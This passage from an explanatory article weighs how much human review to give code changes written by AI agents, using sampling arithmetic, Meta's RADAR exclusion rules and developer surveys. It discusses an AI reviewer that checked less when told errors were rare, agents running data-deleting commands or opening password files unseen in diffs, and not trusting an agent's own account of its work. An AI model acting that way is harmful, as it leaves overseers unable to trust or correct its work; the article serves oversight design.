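With a step size of 0.01 and a random share of 0.1, the team would need 2,200 errors before this limit fell to five percentage points, or 22,000 changes if one in ten has a defect. The researchers tested the procedure on screening harmful requests and labelling text and data, but not on code.

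Guessing the error rate instead of measuring it can let errors through. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each with nine figures, that another AI had drafted from company filings. When the reviewer's instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. With the true rate, it let none through. People might react differently, but a team that overestimates its agent's reliability also has a reason to check less.

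### Changes that someone should always read

Random reading does little to catch rare, severe errors. Suppose one change in 2,000 exposes customers' data, and the flags pick out half of these changes. At the reading rates in the invented example, random reading would catch one of the unflagged ones about once every 57,000 changes. The team would probably learn about the problem from a customer first.

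Showing that such errors are rare also takes a lot of reading. Lijo points out that a team can be 95% confident that an error rate is below a given level if it finds no errors in about N checks, where N is three divided by that level. For a level of 0.85%, that is 352 checks. For one in 2,000, it is about 6,000 full readings, which would take 4,000 hours at 40 minutes each.

The escape formula doesn't help either, because it counts a leak of every customer's invoices the same as a misspelt label. A team can instead decide for each kind of code whether reading every change is worth the time. It is worthwhile if

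chance of a severe defect × share that reading catches × cost of an escape > reading time

For example, if one change in 200 to a payment system has a defect that would take 500 hours to fix, reading each change saves an average of 0.005 × 0.7 × 30,000 = 105 minutes for every 40 spent. Reading a change to the colour of a button would save almost no time on average.

In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 50% said they required extra human review for high-risk changes, and 65% wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

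RADAR also has fixed rules that apply however low the predicted risk is. It doesn't approve changes to open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), or code that requires additional reviews. For changes written by people, it also excludes certain files and any diff containing certain phrases. Meta permanently blocks some automated tasks that have caused incidents. It also excludes automated tasks whose names contain words such as "test", so that they can't change its test infrastructure without human review.

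Software can apply most of these rules without relying on the agent's account of its work. Letting another model decide what to read in full would be risky. When Maddila and colleagues classified 2,000 comments from Meta's existing AI reviewer, only 2.0% were about security, compared with 19.1% of the human comments that had led to improvements.

Rules based on file names are easy to apply but imprecise. Meta once had experts list the files that developers shouldn't change during busy periods. Abreu and colleagues explain that the list needed constant updating and reflected the experts' impressions of risk. It also blocked harmless changes, such as a new comment in a risky file.

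The opposite mistake is worse. The lost ownership check was in the invoice export, which a team might not list as security code. A rule based on content would be more likely to catch it, for example by requiring someone to read any diff that adds or removes a reference to an owner, a permission or a password. A reasonable starting list would cover:

- logins, permissions and personal data
- payments and financial records
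- commands that delete data or change how the program stores it
- settings for deploying the program
- edits to existing tests, and to the list itself

Even a reviewer who reads the whole diff can miss that an agent ran a command that deleted data or opened a file of passwords, because neither would appear in the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. For work on live systems, someone should also read the commands in the transcript, or the team should stop the agent from running dangerous ones without permission.

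Mandatory reading needn't take much time if the list is short. Suppose the list covers 5% of the changes in the invented example, and the flags and random readings pick these changes as often as any others. The share of changes read in full rises from 23.5% to 27.3%, which adds an average of about 1.5 minutes per change. In the code on the list, the share of defects that escape falls from 61.5% to 30%.

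A single reader still misses three in ten defects, which is a lot when the defects are severe. A second person who reads the change independently and catches the same share would reduce the share missed to 9%, but only if the two don't tend to miss the same defects.
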